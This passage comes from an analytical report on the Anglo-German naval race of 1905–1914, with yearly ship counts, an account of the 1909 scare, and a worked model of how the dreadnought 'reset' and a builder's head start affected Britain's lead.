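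Farley seems to be right about the ship, since Germany had its own all-big-gun design before Portsmouth laid Dreadnought's keel. The two views have much the same implication for the naval balance, since under either one Britain could not expect to keep the design to itself for long. Britain had a head start in building the new type because Germany decided late to build it and any large ship took years to complete.

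### The balance year by year

The table below counts dreadnoughts and battlecruisers using their keel-laying and commissioning dates. It includes the battlecruiser Australia, which belonged to the new Australian navy, and leaves out Blücher. Some German keel-laying dates differ by a few months between lists, so the figures for ships under construction could be off by one.

| Date | British in service | British building | German in service | German building | Ratio, in service | Ratio, with ships building |
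|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1906 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| End of 1907 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 4 | – | 2.00 |
| End of 1908 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 9 | – | 1.11 |
| End of 1909 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 3.50 | 1.33 |
| End of 1910 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 11 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| End of 1911 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 11 | 1.56 | 1.35 |
| End of 1912 | 22 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 1.69 | 1.48 |
| End of 1913 | 27 | 13 | 17 | 9 | 1.59 | 1.54 |
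| 4 August 1914 | 29 | 13 | 18 | 9 | 1.61 | 1.56 |

Published totals for the outbreak of war vary, mostly because they include different ships. Many books give 29 British ships in service to 17 German. That leaves out Grosser Kurfürst, which Germany commissioned on 30 July 1914 but which was far from ready to fight. Some popular lists give Germany 22, a figure they can reach only by adding unfinished ships and perhaps Blücher.

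Bönker counts 45 British and 26 German dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction, while the dates of the keels give 42 and 27. His German figure equals the number that Germany eventually finished, so it probably leaves out Sachsen, which was begun in April 1914 and never completed. The British total reaches 45 if it includes either the three battleships that British yards were building for Turkey and Chile, which Britain took over after the war began, or three others that the navy had ordered but not started. On any of these counts, Britain led by between 1.5 and 1.75 to 1.

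### The scare of 1909

At the end of 1908 Britain had ten ships of the new types built or building, and Germany had nine. Three of the British ships were finished and none of the German ones were, but ships under construction in 1908 would be in the battle line by 1911. Britain had let Germany come this close. In December 1907 the Admiralty had proposed starting only one battleship and one battlecruiser the following year, which suited a Liberal government that wanted to spend money on social reform, while Germany started five ships in 1908.

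That autumn the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany was building an extra battleship. In fact the Schichau company had asked for an early contract for one of the ships planned for 1909, to avoid laying off workers at Danzig. The Admiralty feared that German yards were secretly stockpiling guns, armour and turrets to finish ships faster once they laid the keels. The British knew that this method worked because Portsmouth had used it for Dreadnought in 1905.

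The Admiralty asked for at least six new capital ships. David Lloyd George, the finance minister, and Churchill, who was then in charge of trade, wanted only four. In February 1909 the Prime Minister, H. H. Asquith, settled the argument by agreeing to four at once and four more by the spring of 1910 if they proved necessary. The possible total of eight was two more than the Admiralty's minimum.

The government defended the plan in the Commons in March, warning that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912. Arthur Balfour, the Conservative leader, put the figure at 21 or more. The Conservatives wanted all eight ships immediately, and one of their MPs gave them the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". In July the naval minister, Reginald McKenna, confirmed the other four, citing in part the dreadnoughts that Italy and Austria-Hungary had begun to build.

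Between July 1909 and June 1910, ten British yards each laid down a capital ship, which no other country's industry could have done. Eight were the ships Parliament had argued about, and the other two were battlecruisers that Australia and New Zealand paid for. The ten ships needed 46 twin turrets. Germany started three capital ships in the same twelve months.

The forecasts were badly wrong. On 1 April 1912 Germany had nine dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service, about half the government's figure and well under half of Balfour's, while Britain had 15. Germany still had only 13 at the end of that year. The forecasters had estimated how fast German yards could build and assumed they would build at that rate. Early contracts did not lead to early completion. Oldenburg, which a yard started in March 1909 at the height of the scare, took 38 months to build.

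The secret German ships did not exist, but Britain still had reason for concern, because the published German programme was large enough to overtake it if it kept building at its 1908 rate. German law provided for 21 capital ships in the programmes up to 1911. Britain had ordered 12 in its programmes up to 1908. If it had kept ordering two a year for the next three years, as it did in 1908, it would have had 18 ships to Germany's 21 by about 1914.

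The naval race also depended on money, and both governments tried to raise it in 1909. Lloyd George's budget that April included the cost of the new ships and higher taxes on the rich. The House of Lords rejected it, setting off a constitutional crisis, but let it through in April 1910 after the government called an election, and Britain got the revenue. In Germany the national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, and the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, had come to doubt that the country could pay for both the largest army and the second-largest navy in Europe. He resigned in July 1909 after failing to get a tax increase through the Reichstag.

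### Bigger guns and new buyers

Newer British ships soon outclassed Dreadnought, as it had outclassed its predecessors. In January 1912 Britain commissioned Orion, which had ten 13.5-inch guns, all on the centreline so that they could all fire to either side. Each shell weighed 1,250 lb, giving a broadside of 12,500 lb, 1.8 times Dreadnought's. This was nearly as large a proportional increase as the 1906 change from four 12-inch guns on the broadside to eight. The newspapers called the new ships super-dreadnoughts. The Queen Elizabeth class, which Britain began later in 1912, had eight 15-inch guns, a broadside of over 15,000 lb and a design speed of about 24 knots.

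By Lanchester's square law, a ship that hits 1.8 times as hard as an older one but is no tougher is worth about 1.35 of the older ships. By this measure, Dreadnought was worth about three-quarters of an Orion after only five years in service. The true figure was probably lower, since Orion also had better armour.

The second reset did not help Germany. Six of the eight British ships of 1909 had the 13.5-inch gun, so the scare had also led to a large first batch of the new type. By August 1914 Britain had 13 ships with 13.5-inch guns, and Germany had nothing bigger than a 12-inch. The first German ship with 15-inch guns, Bayern, entered service in 1916, more than a year after Queen Elizabeth. The dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service in August 1914 could nominally fire a combined broadside of about 270,000 lb for Britain and 130,000 lb for Germany, a ratio of 2.1 to 1, compared with 1.6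 to 1 by number of ships. The broadside ratio slightly overstates Britain's advantage, because many British armour-piercing shells proved defective at Jutland and German ships were generally better protected.

Britain fared better from the breakthrough of 1912 than from that of 1906, in part because it had a smaller lead to lose. At the end of 1911 it led in 12-inch dreadnoughts by only about 1.6 to 1, compared with 3.5 to 1 in first-class battleships before 1906. It was also starting more ships than Germany by then, so it got more ships of each new type.

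Countries that had hardly counted as naval powers could also now buy their way into the first rank one dreadnought at a time, because the older fleets they lacked had lost much of their value. Brazil ordered two dreadnoughts from British firms, and Armstrong laid the keel of the first, Minas Geraes, in April 1907, about six weeks before any German yard started one. It had twelve 12-inch guns and was for a short time perhaps the most powerful battleship afloat. Argentina responded by ordering two from American yards, and Chile and Turkey ordered theirs in Britain.

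In November 1910 the crew of the Brazilian battleship Minas Geraes, most of whom were poor black sailors, mutinied against flogging and turned the ship's guns towards Rio de Janeiro. The government gave in. Brazil had bought a first-class battleship without having a navy that could run one, and it could not buy trained crews like those of Britain and Germany.

The foreign orders kept British yards and gun makers busy and gave Britain a small reserve of battleships. When war began, Britain seized two nearly finished Turkish battleships, one of which Brazil had ordered and then sold, and bought one of the Chilean pair. Germany gained nothing comparable from its own foreign customers.

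These orders made little difference to the Anglo-German balance, but the spread of dreadnoughts made it harder for Britain to meet its older two-power standard, which compared its fleet with the next two navies combined. In 1904 it had 49 first-class battleships against 34 for France and Germany, a margin of 15. In August 1914 it had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers against 18 for Germany and ten for the United States, a margin of one. By then Britain had dropped the two-power standard for one aimed at Germany, a change that Bellin (2023), in *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, dates to the 1910s. Churchill, who had become naval minister in 1911, told Parliament in March 1912 that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany. The table shows that its lead was almost exactly that large when the war began.

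### How close Germany came

Over the winter of 1908–9, Britain led Germany by only 10 to 9 in ships of the new types built or under construction. By the end of 1909 Britain's lead had widened again to 16 to 12, and it grew in most years after that. The popular claim that Dreadnought let Germany compete on near-equal terms is therefore true only for a few months, and only by this count.

Germany never came so close in ships that were ready to fight. The gap was narrowest in the autumn of 1912, when Germany had just commissioned Friedrich der Grosse and four British ships were a few weeks from joining the fleet. For about a month Britain had 18 ships to Germany's 13, or 1.4 to 1. This count slightly overstates Germany's strength, because its navy commissioned ships at the start of their trials, some time before they joined the fleet.

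Germany had still gained a great deal since 1905. Its disadvantage in the ships that mattered most had shrunk from about 3.5 to 1, or 2 to 1 in ships with full crews, to about 1.6 to 1, close to the three-to-two ratio that Tirpitz had wanted. But Germany would have come close to that ratio without Dreadnought. If Britain had kept building at its 1900–4 rate and Germany had built at its planned rate, the ratio between the old-style fleets would have reached about 1.7 to 1 by the 1920s. Dreadnought brought that forward by about ten years, but Germany did not get far past it because Britain responded by building faster.

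Tirpitz's ratio was also less useful than he had hoped. His plan assumed Britain would have to keep much of its fleet elsewhere, but by 1912 nearly all British dreadnoughts were in home waters.

Germany began to fall back in 1912. The Reichstag's budget priorities shifted to the army that year, according to *The Origins of German Seapower* (Weir, 1982). Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan, and German generals wanted more men. The last navy law, also passed in 1912, authorized three more battleships, but German yards started only three capital ships that year and three the next, while Britain started seven and then six. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, had gone to Berlin in February to seek an agreement. The Germans offered to accept British superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in a war that Germany had not started. Britain refused, since it already had superiority.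 Germany kept building battleships, laying down Sachsen in April 1914, but it had stopped trying to close the gap.

Historians disagree about whether the outcome was ever in doubt. Bönker holds that the race "was decided almost as soon as it started" and that clear-headed people in both countries saw this at the time. Holger Herwig, in *'Luxury' Fleet* (1980), attributes the outcome in large part to money, arguing that the rising price of each ship, added to the cost of the canal and the army's demands, was more than the German government could raise in taxes. Arthur Marder, whose history of the Royal Navy in Fisher's time was the standard work for decades, took the danger of 1909 more seriously and thought that the four extra ships of that year gave Britain its narrow margin in the first months of the war.

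The figures support Marder on the size of the margin. Without those four ships, Britain would have entered the war with 25 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 18, or 1.4 to 1. In the autumn of 1912 it would have had 16 to Germany's 13. Britain also could not keep every ship in the North Sea. By November 1914 a mine had sunk Audacious, and the Admiralty had sent three battlecruisers to the Atlantic to look for the German cruisers that had won at Coronel.

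Bönker and Herwig are right that Germany could not have won a long contest in which Britain was willing to spend. But that willingness was in doubt until 1909, when the cabinet was split over whether to build four ships or six, and Britain did not have the taxes to pay for eight until April 1910.

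## The arithmetic of a reset: old stock, building rates and head start

The drop in Britain's lead over Germany between 1904 and 1914 overstates how much Dreadnought reduced that lead, because German building would have narrowed the gap anyway and the 1914 count gives the old battleships no value. A fair test compares Britain's lead after the reset with the lead it would have had without one, which we can estimate with a small model.

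The model is an illustration made for this report, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. *A Numerical Model of the Anglo-German Dreadnought Race* (Lambelet, 1975) presents an earlier formal model of the race.

### The model

The leader starts with a stock of *S* old ships and the follower with *s*. The leader adds *R* ships a year and the follower adds *r*. If nobody invents a new type, the leader's advantage after *T* years is

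(*S* + *RT*) / (*s* + *rT*).

Now suppose the leader introduces a new type at the start. Every old ship on both sides falls to its residual value, *w*, which for Dreadnought depends on guns, speed and armour. The leader builds the new type at once. The follower builds nothing during the leader's head start of *h* years, and then builds the new type at its usual rate. Once the head start is over, the leader's advantage is

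(*wS* + *RT*) / (*ws* + *r*(*T* − *h*)).

In the worked example, the leader has 50 old ships and builds four new ones a year, while the follower has 20 and builds 2.5 a year. The leader therefore has 2.5 times as many old ships as the follower and builds 1.6 times as fast.

### Why a reset makes time run faster

Take the simplest case first, in which both sides switch to the new type on the same day, so that *h* is zero. Dividing the top and bottom of the second formula by *w* gives

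(*S* + *R*(*T*/*w*)) / (*s* + *r*(*T*/*w*)).

This is the no-reset formula with *T*/*w* in place of *T*, so the reset makes the ratio change 1/*w* times as fast. If an old ship is worth 0.4 of a new one, each new ship counts for 2.5 old ones, and a year of building changes the ratio as much as 2.5 years would without a reset. In the example, the leader's advantage would fall from 2.5:1 to 2:1 in ten years without a reset, but in four years with a simultaneous one.

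The ratio does not change on the day of the reset, since both stocks shrink in the same proportion. It then moves towards *R*/*r* faster than it would have without the reset, because new ships outweigh the reduced old stock sooner. This hurts a leader whose stock ratio is higher than its rate ratio, as Britain's was in 1905, and helps one whose stock ratio is lower. Suppose the leader had only 22 old ships to the follower's 20 but still built four a year to 2.5. After four years it would lead by 1.27 to 1 without a reset and by 1.38 to 1 with one. This is roughly why Britain fared well when the 13.5-inch gun arrived in 1912.

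### What a head start buys

A head start pushes the other way, because the follower loses *h* years of building. The leader is better off at first and falls behind the no-reset path later, if it ever does. Setting the two formulas equal gives the date from which the leader is worse off:

*T*\* = *hrS* / [(1 − *w*)(*Sr* − *sR*) − *hrR*].

If the bottom line is zero or negative, that date never comes.

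The condition is easier to see in years of building. The leader's 50 old ships represent 12.5 years of work at four ships a year, and the follower's 20 represent eight years at 2.5 a year. A reset that made old ships worthless would therefore destroy 4.5 more years of the leader's work than of the follower's. If old ships keep 0.4 of their value, the extra loss is 60% of that, or 2.7 years. A head start at least as long as the extra loss offsets it permanently, while a shorter one only delays the point when the leader is worse off.

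| Residual value of an old ship | Leader worse off after, with a six-month head start | Leader worse off after, with an 18-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.4 | 2.8 years | 15.6 years |
| 0.7 | 7.4 years | never |

The results depend heavily on the length of the head start and how much value the old ships keep. A leader that expects to be copied within six months should expect to regret the reset fairly soon if nobody else would have made it. With an 18-month head start and old ships that keep some value, the disadvantage comes so late that other things will probably have changed the balance by then.

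### If the rival goes first

The comparison so far assumes that the old type would have lasted if the leader had not introduced the new one. But the follower might have introduced it first, and the leader would then have built nothing for *h* years. The next table gives the leader's advantage in all three cases, with a residual value of 0.4 and a head start of 18 months for whoever goes first.

| Years after the start | Leader goes first | Nobody does | Rival goes first |
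|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 2.36 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 2.39 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 20 | 1.84 | 1.86 | 1.62 |

After ten years, a leader that moved first is barely better off than if the new type had never appeared, but it is well ahead of where it would be if its rival had moved first. A rival's move does most of its damage in the first 18 months. The leader does not recover that loss, because by then the ratio is already close to the 1.6 at which it will settle.

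The worst case for the leader is a rival's move that makes old ships worthless. The leader would then have no useful ships until it began to build, and with the same 18-month delay it would not catch up until the fourth year.

By Lanchester's square law, a fleet with an advantage of 2.05 to 1 would destroy its enemy and have 87% of its own strength left, while a fleet with 1.64 to 1 would have 79% left. The leader wins comfortably either way, but the difference in losses matters more to a strategy like Tirpitz's, which relied on the damage a losing fleet could do.

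### How the real figures compare

At the start of 1904, Britain had 53 first- and second-class ships and Germany had 18, close to the example's 50 and 20. Counting only first-class ships, Britain led 49 to 14, or 3.5 to 1, so the example understates how much Britain had to lose.

The example's building-rate ratio of 1.6 matches the 60% standard that Churchill announced in 1912. Skold (2023), in *The Race with No Finish Line*, a strategic study of the race, finds that the ratio of British to German capital ships averaged 1.66 from 1906 to 1915. But both countries built faster than in the example. Britain laid 42 keels up to August 1914, or 4.8 a year, and Germany laid 27 in the seven years after it started, or 3.8 a year. The ratio while both were building was therefore nearer 1.25 to 1, and part of Britain's final margin came from Germany's late start.

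With these figures, the first-class fleets of 1904 and a residual value of 0.4 for old ships, the model gives Britain an advantage of 1.89 to 1 in August 1914, counting ships under construction. Without a reset, the same building rates would have given 1.90, so the reset had barely reduced Britain's advantage by the time the war began. The figure falls to 1.56, a serious loss, if old ships were worthless, and rises to 2.02, a small gain, if they kept 0.6 of their value.

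The head start is 34 months if it is measured between the completion of Dreadnought and that of Nassau, instead of between their keel-layings. In the worked example, that would be long enough for the leader never to be worse off.

In his essay *Arms Races*, the American political scientist Huntington (1958) gives a more dramatic account, putting the fall in British superiority at 40 or 50%. He compares Britain's lead over Germany of 63 to 26 in pre-dreadnoughts with its lead of 12 to nine in authorised dreadnoughts in 1908. The ratio does fall by 45%, but this assumes that the 63 old ships had become worthless. At a residual value of 0.4, counting old and new ships together gives Britain a lead of 1.92 to 1, a fall of about a fifth. Huntington still thinks that Britain kept a clear lead, with German strength peaking at 64% of the British in 1911. That agrees with the count of finished ships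 at the end of that year, although the gap was briefly narrower in the autumn of 1912.

Skold counts only first-rate ships, which also amounts to giving older ships a residual value of zero. He uses "reset" to mean a temporary boost to Britain, nearly the opposite of its meaning here. Both usages make sense because, if only the new type counts, the ratio of the leader's ships to the follower's is infinite until the follower finishes its first ship, and then falls towards the ratio of their building rates.

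The worked example overstates the leader's advantage in the middle years, putting it at about 2.2 to 1 after seven years. At the end of 1912, Britain had 22 ships of the new types in service to Germany's 13. According to Hansard (1913), it also had 31 pre-dreadnoughts launched within the last 15 years, to Germany's 19. If each old ship counts as 0.4 of a new one, Britain's advantage was 1.67 to 1. Hansard (1912) records that when an MP asked in November 1912 whether Britain had a two-to-one superiority in dreadnoughts and pre-dreadnoughts combined, Churchill said no.

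### Ageing fleets

The model assumes that old ships never wear out, which makes a reset look worse than it is. According to the same answer in Hansard, the 31 and 19 recent pre-dreadnoughts would be down to 17 and 14 by March 1916. Britain's lead in them would have dropped from 1.63 to 1 to 1.21 to 1 just because its ships were older.

The worked example changes a good deal if the old ships on both sides retire evenly over 20 years. With an 18-month head start and a residual value of 0.4, the leader is never worse off than without the reset. After ten years it leads by 1.98 to 1, against 1.86 to 1 without the new type. A leader with an ageing fleet gives up less by making its old ships obsolete, because it would have retired them anyway. But with a head start of only six months, the leader is worse off from about the third year to the sixteenth.

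### Building rates that respond

The largest weakness of the model is that it holds *R* and *r* fixed. Whether Dreadnought hurt Britain depends heavily on what Germany would have built otherwise. The calculation for 1914 assumed that Germany would have laid down 3.8 ships a year even without the new type. Suppose instead that both countries had gone on starting battleships at the rates of 1900–4, which were 2.6 and two a year. Britain would then have led by about 2.3 to 1 in 1914, and the 1.89 with the reset looks like a real loss. Tirpitz's ambitions before Dreadnought suggest that Germany would have built faster anyway, but nobody can say by how much. (The comparison is also rough because the later totals include battlecruisers and the earlier ones leave out large cruisers.)

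Britain set its building rate in response to Germany's. Churchill's plan in Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912–13* was to start four and three capital ships in alternate years for six years, a total of 21, against 12 under the existing German law. If Germany added two, Britain would add four, and if Germany added three, Britain would add six. The ratio of British to German building would rise from 1.75 to 1.79 or 1.80, so Germany could not improve its long-run position by building more as long as Britain could afford to keep the promise. Churchill also offered to drop five British ships if Germany skipped its three ships of 1913.

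Churchill also expected the building ratio to rise as the pre-dreadnoughts lost value. He argued that the 60% standard was enough for the moment only because Britain had a great superiority in older ships. But that superiority was large only if ships launched more than 15 years earlier were counted. Among the older ships launched within 15 years, Britain's advantage was 1.63 to 1, hardly more than the 1.6 to 1 he wanted in dreadnoughts.

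### Money and upkeep

A new type usually costs more, so a fixed budget buys fewer ships. In 1906 prices rose by about a sixth for Britain and more than half for Germany. With fixed budgets, the building rates in the worked example would have fallen from 4 to about 3.4 for Britain and from 2.5 to about 1.6 for Germany, raising the ratio between them from 1.6 to 2.1. Germany avoided this by spending more.

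Germany was already paying more per ton for battleships before the change. Figures in Hansard's *Naval Construction* for battleships completed in the six years to March 1906 work out at about £73 a ton for Britain and £92 for Germany. The model also counts every new ship as one unit, although the battlecruiser Lion cost £1.94 million and the battleship Orion £1.71 million, apparently without their guns (Hansard's *Battleships (Cost)* (1912)).

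Old ships also cost money to keep. Churchill noted that a country can easily raise its building rate while it has no large fleet to maintain, and he expected upkeep to slow the Germans down in time. On this view, a large stock also holds down the leader's own *R*. Laying up old ships after a reset frees crews and money for new ones, but the model does not include this benefit to the leader.

### Geography

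A worldwide ratio is a poor guide to the balance of ships that can reach a particular battle. In the worked example, if the leader has to keep ten new ships elsewhere after ten years, its local advantage falls from 2.05 to 1.71. Britain avoided most of this loss by keeping nearly all its dreadnoughts at home. An old battleship's residual value also depended on where it was. One off Africa, with no dreadnought within a thousand miles, had lost almost none of its value.

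### Ratios and differences

Churchill told the Commons that battles "are not decided by ratios or percentages" and that fleets in war should be compared by subtraction. If two fleets destroy each other ship for ship, the larger one has the difference left. After ten years in the worked example, a leader that went first has the equivalent of 60 new ships to the follower's 29, a difference of 31. If nobody had introduced the new type, it would have 90 old ships to 45, a difference of 45. Going first slightly improves the leader's ratio but reduces the difference by 14 ships.

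But the 31 ships are new and the 45 are old, worth only 18 of the new type at a residual value of 0.4. A difference, unlike a ratio, depends on the unit, and the right unit depends on what the surviving ships have to do next. If they must face a third navy that has also modernised, having 31 instead of 45 is a real loss, but against older fleets the 31 new ships would be worth more than the 45 old ones.

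Churchill also said that if all the world's dreadnoughts sank that night, Britain's superiority would increase, because the older ships would become the strongest afloat again. A war of attrition would, in effect, undo the reset. By Huntington's totals he was right, since Britain's lead of 63 to 26 in older ships was bigger than its lead in dreadnoughts. If only the more recent of the older ships are counted, he was narrowly wrong, because Britain led by 1.63 to 1 in those and by 15 to nine, or 1.67 to 1, in dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service.

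### Repeated resets

The model has one reset, whereas Orion outclassed Dreadnought within about five years. Suppose that a reset comes every *τ* years and the leader always goes first. After several rounds, its advantage just before each new reset settles at

(*R*/*r*) × *τ* / (*τ* − *h*).

Neither the original stocks nor the residual value appears in this formula. With a reset every five years and an 18-month head start each time, the leader in the example holds a ratio of 2.29 to 1 indefinitely, well above its building ratio of 1.6. If the follower always gets the head start, the fraction inverts and the leader holds only 1.12 to 1. With resets every four years, a follower that always got the head start would draw level.

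Huntington argues that rapid innovation pushes rivals towards equality, and compares it to a series of short dashes that each start from a fresh line. The formula supports the idea that each innovation restarts the race, but not that rivals become equal. Rivals with unequal shipbuilding capacity move towards unequal fleets, unless the weaker one keeps innovating first.

He also suggests that if Germany had introduced a super-dreadnought in 1909, Britain could never have established its clear superiority. "Never" is too strong, but Britain would have entered the war with a much thinner margin. At the end of 1909, Britain had 16 ships built or building to Germany's 12. If each counts as three-quarters of a super-dreadnought and Germany gets an 18-month head start at the example's building rates, Britain's ratio falls to 0.94 to 1, then recovers to about 1.2 after five years and 1.35 after ten.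 Germany had little chance of getting that head start, because British yards were already laying down ships with the 13.5-inch gun in the winter of 1909–10.

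## Why the Admiralty went first, and whether it should have

A leader with a large fleet gains from moving first if a rival is about to move, and has little reason to hurry otherwise. In 1905 the Admiralty had to judge whether a rival was about to move. For much of the previous century it had preferred to wait, and many of Fisher's critics thought it should have waited again.

### The older policy of waiting

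Sir Baldwin Walker, who oversaw warship building as Surveyor of the Navy, gave the best-known statement of the old policy in 1858, when France was starting to build armoured frigates. In a memorandum quoted in James Phinney Baxter's *The Introduction of the Ironclad Warship* (1933), he wrote that Britain, because its navy was so large, should avoid any important change that would require a new class of very costly ships "until such a course is forced upon her" by foreign powers. Once a foreign power built formidable ships of a new kind, Britain had to build similar ones. Walker thought France had just done so and advised the Admiralty to start at once, which led to the first British ironclads.

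Walker wanted Britain to wait until a rival moved and then to build faster than the rival could. People who cite him for the policy of waiting tend to forget the second half. His rule could work only if Britain heard of the new ship early, could catch up before the rival had enough of them to be dangerous, and was willing to pay.

Andrew Lambert's *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* argues that Britain deliberately let the French take the lead because its maritime industry was far superior and it expected to outbuild them if necessary. Britain also prepared for the change, and by March 1858 its designers had drawn up their own armoured frigate.

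Delaying a better battleship preserved more of a fleet's useful life in the age of wooden ships than it could in 1905. Each generation of sailing battleships was only slightly better than the last, and Lambert points out that Victory was still fit for battle at Trafalgar at forty years old. A navy that made such ships obsolete would have lost decades of use from them. By 1905 officials no longer counted battleships older than 20 or 25 years, and the ships of the mid-1890s were already well behind the newest ones.

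Britain had also lost some of its advantage in building speed. By the American estimate of 1907, Germany and Japan could finish a battleship about as quickly as Britain. Britain could still build more ships at once, but it could no longer be sure of finishing its first one before a German ship that had started several months earlier.

### How close the other navies were

Vittorio Cuniberti, an Italian naval architect, first offered the idea to his own government, which declined because of the cost but let him publish the design. It appeared in Jane's yearbook in 1903 as an ideal battleship for the British fleet. He thought that only a very powerful and very rich navy could afford such ships, and that a squadron of six would deter any enemy. On paper his ship was better than Dreadnought in almost every way, but a 17,000-ton ship probably couldn't have achieved all of that. Still, the article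 made the general idea public, and any navy could work on a more practical version.

Japan was the first to start building an all-big-gun battleship. It laid the keel of Satsuma in May 1905, five months before Dreadnought's, and planned to fit twelve 12-inch guns. It could not get enough of them, so it completed the ship with four and used 10-inch guns in place of the rest.

The Americans began design work in 1904, and Congress authorised two battleships in March 1905, which became South Carolina and Michigan. They had eight 12-inch guns in four turrets, all on the centreline, with the inner turrets raised to fire over the outer ones. This gave them the same eight-gun broadside as Dreadnought with two fewer guns. Fisher's Committee on Designs had considered raised turrets and rejected them because it feared the blast would harm the men aiming the guns in the turret below. The American ships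 were slower than Dreadnought because they had piston engines, but their gun layout was better, and most navies eventually adopted it.

| Ship | Heavy guns as planned | Keel laid | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satsuma (Japan) | twelve 12-inch | May 1905 | March 1910 |
| Dreadnought (Britain) | ten 12-inch | October 1905 | December 1906 |
| Michigan and South Carolina (United States) | eight 12-inch | December 1906 | early 1910 |
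| Nassau (Germany) | twelve 11-inch | July 1907 | October 1909 |

According to 1914-1918-online, the Admiralty's leaders had learned of American, Italian and Japanese plans for all-big-gun ships and designed Dreadnought to get in ahead of them. The American and Japanese plans were serious, but the Italian plan was a weak reason to hurry because the government in Rome had already turned it down. The Admiralty did not need foreigners to give it the idea. It had considered and rejected an all-12-inch armament for the Lord Nelsons, and Fisher had been sketching ships with a uniform armament for several years before he took charge in October 1904. He never credited the Italian designer Cuniberti.

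At least four navies had therefore arrived at much the same design by the spring of 1905. The Germans had theirs by March, the same month Fisher's committee reported. But none of them was moving fast. The Americans did not order their two ships until March 1906, a month after Dreadnought's launch, and took three years to build them. The new type was certainly coming, but without Dreadnought the first foreign example might not have joined a fleet until about 1910.

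### What Fisher hoped to gain

Fisher wanted a fast ship with many heavy guns because it could choose its range and hit harder at that range. He also had to save money. The government was still paying for the Boer War, and the navy's annual budget fell from £36.9 million in 1904–5 to £31.4 million in 1907–8. Navy General Board, a naval history website, describes a policy summary Fisher put together in January 1907, in which he treated cost effectiveness as the ship's main advantage. He also expected later ships to bring in other ideas.

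Dreadnought cost about 17% more than a Lord Nelson, but it could still have saved money. If a Lord Nelson was worth between 0.7 and 0.9 of a Dreadnought in battle, the extra money bought between 11% and 43% more fighting value, so on building cost alone the new ship could have been anything from a slight loss to a good bargain. The case is stronger for running costs, because a crew of about the same size manned a more powerful ship. Fisher was removing 154 older ships from the active list at the same time, partly to free their crews.

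Some writers, including McKeon in *Lessons of the Dreadnought*, think Britain built the ship quickly to signal to Germany that it could build more and bigger ships, and build them faster. McKeon is a novelist and cites no document for this, but the claim fits other things Fisher did at the time.

Soon after taking office, Fisher told Edward VII that Britain could seize the German fleet at Kiel. Lord Selborne, the naval minister, wrote to the Prime Minister in December 1904 that Fisher had meant it. But the Admiralty's records contain no study of such an attack, and Fisher repeated the story to a journalist he had only recently met, so he probably wanted it to spread. Newspapers with links to Fisher were meanwhile suggesting that Britain destroy the German fleet before it grew. The German government took all this seriously. On Christmas Eve the chancellor told the British ambassador that many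 Germans expected an attack, and that winter the Kaiser had his staffs plan to seize Denmark and close the Baltic. If Fisher wanted such talk to frighten Berlin, he would also have seen the value of building a battleship in a year.

Displaying building speed also had a practical use, because Walker's policy of waiting and outbuilding deters a rival only if the rival believes that Britain can do it. Portsmouth's speed was some evidence that it could, but the evidence was misleading because the yard could not have built a whole fleet that fast.

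The Admiralty also had a simpler reason for haste. It regarded the design as experimental and decided to order no more battleships of the type until it had tried the first one at sea, so every month saved on Dreadnought brought the next three battleships forward. The Admiralty made an exception for the three battlecruisers, which the yards began in early 1906, months before Dreadnought's trials.

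McKeon also suggests that the British expected the cost of widening the Kiel Canal to keep Germany out of the race. Fisher was certainly pleased by the gap in German building that followed. In an October 1907 letter to the king, which he later published, he claimed that as of that March Germany had not begun a battleship or large cruiser for eighteen months, because Dreadnought had paralysed it. He had overlooked Blücher, and by the time he wrote, Germany had four dreadnoughts under construction. His pleasure at the delay afterwards is also rather weak evidence that he had planned it.

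### The critics

Admiral Sir Frederick Richards, the navy's professional head for most of the 1890s, made the best-known complaint. He said that Britain had "morally scrapped and labelled obsolete" its whole fleet when the fleet was at its most efficient and practically equal to all the other navies in the world combined (quoted in Marder, *From the Dreadnought to Scapa Flow*, vol. 1, 1961).

Richards exaggerated the British fleet's strength relative to other navies, but not wildly. In 1904 Britain had 49 first-class battleships, against 58 for France, Germany, Russia and the United States together, and Russia then lost many of its battleships at Tsushima. His claim that Britain had scrapped the fleet is weaker, because a recent pre-dreadnought kept perhaps half to two-thirds of its value. He also assumed that the old ships would have held their position if Britain had not built Dreadnought,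 but American, Japanese and German plans make that unlikely for more than a few years.

Richards had a better point when he used the word "labelled". Fisher promoted Dreadnought so energetically that the public began to divide all battleships into those before it and those after. Navy General Board notes that this division still shapes how historians see the period. Politicians then counted only dreadnoughts, so a country with about 50 older battleships panicked in 1909 over a lead of ten to nine. Dreadnought's guns had already made the older ships less valuable. Fisher's publicity reduced their value further, at least in Parliament, and he could have built the same ship without it.

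Lloyd George, who had just become finance minister, attacked the policy in a speech at the Queen's Hall in London in July 1908, restating Walker's rule without mentioning Walker. He said Britain had not been satisfied with its overwhelming superiority at sea. He said of the dreadnoughts, "We did not require them. Nobody was building them", and added that if anyone had started, Britain could have built them faster than any other country.

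Lloyd George was wrong that nobody was building dreadnoughts, as the Japanese and American ships show, though he was right if he meant Germany, which had a design but no ship. He was also right that Britain could outbuild anyone, as ten British yards showed in 1909–10. But outbuilding a rival requires a government willing to pay, and a few months after this speech Lloyd George was arguing for fewer ships than the Admiralty wanted. This is a serious weakness of waiting, because the leader saves money now but must find much more at short notice.

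Sir William White, who had designed Majestic, objected that the new ships put the navy's eggs into "vast, costly, majestic, but vulnerable baskets", again as quoted by Marder. A mine that sank a large ship would do more damage than one that sank a small ship, as the loss of Audacious in 1914 showed. But Germany also had to concentrate its strength in large ships, and it had fewer of them. White's argument would have supported British restraint only if other countries had been willing to keep building small ships too.

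### Incumbents and new inventions

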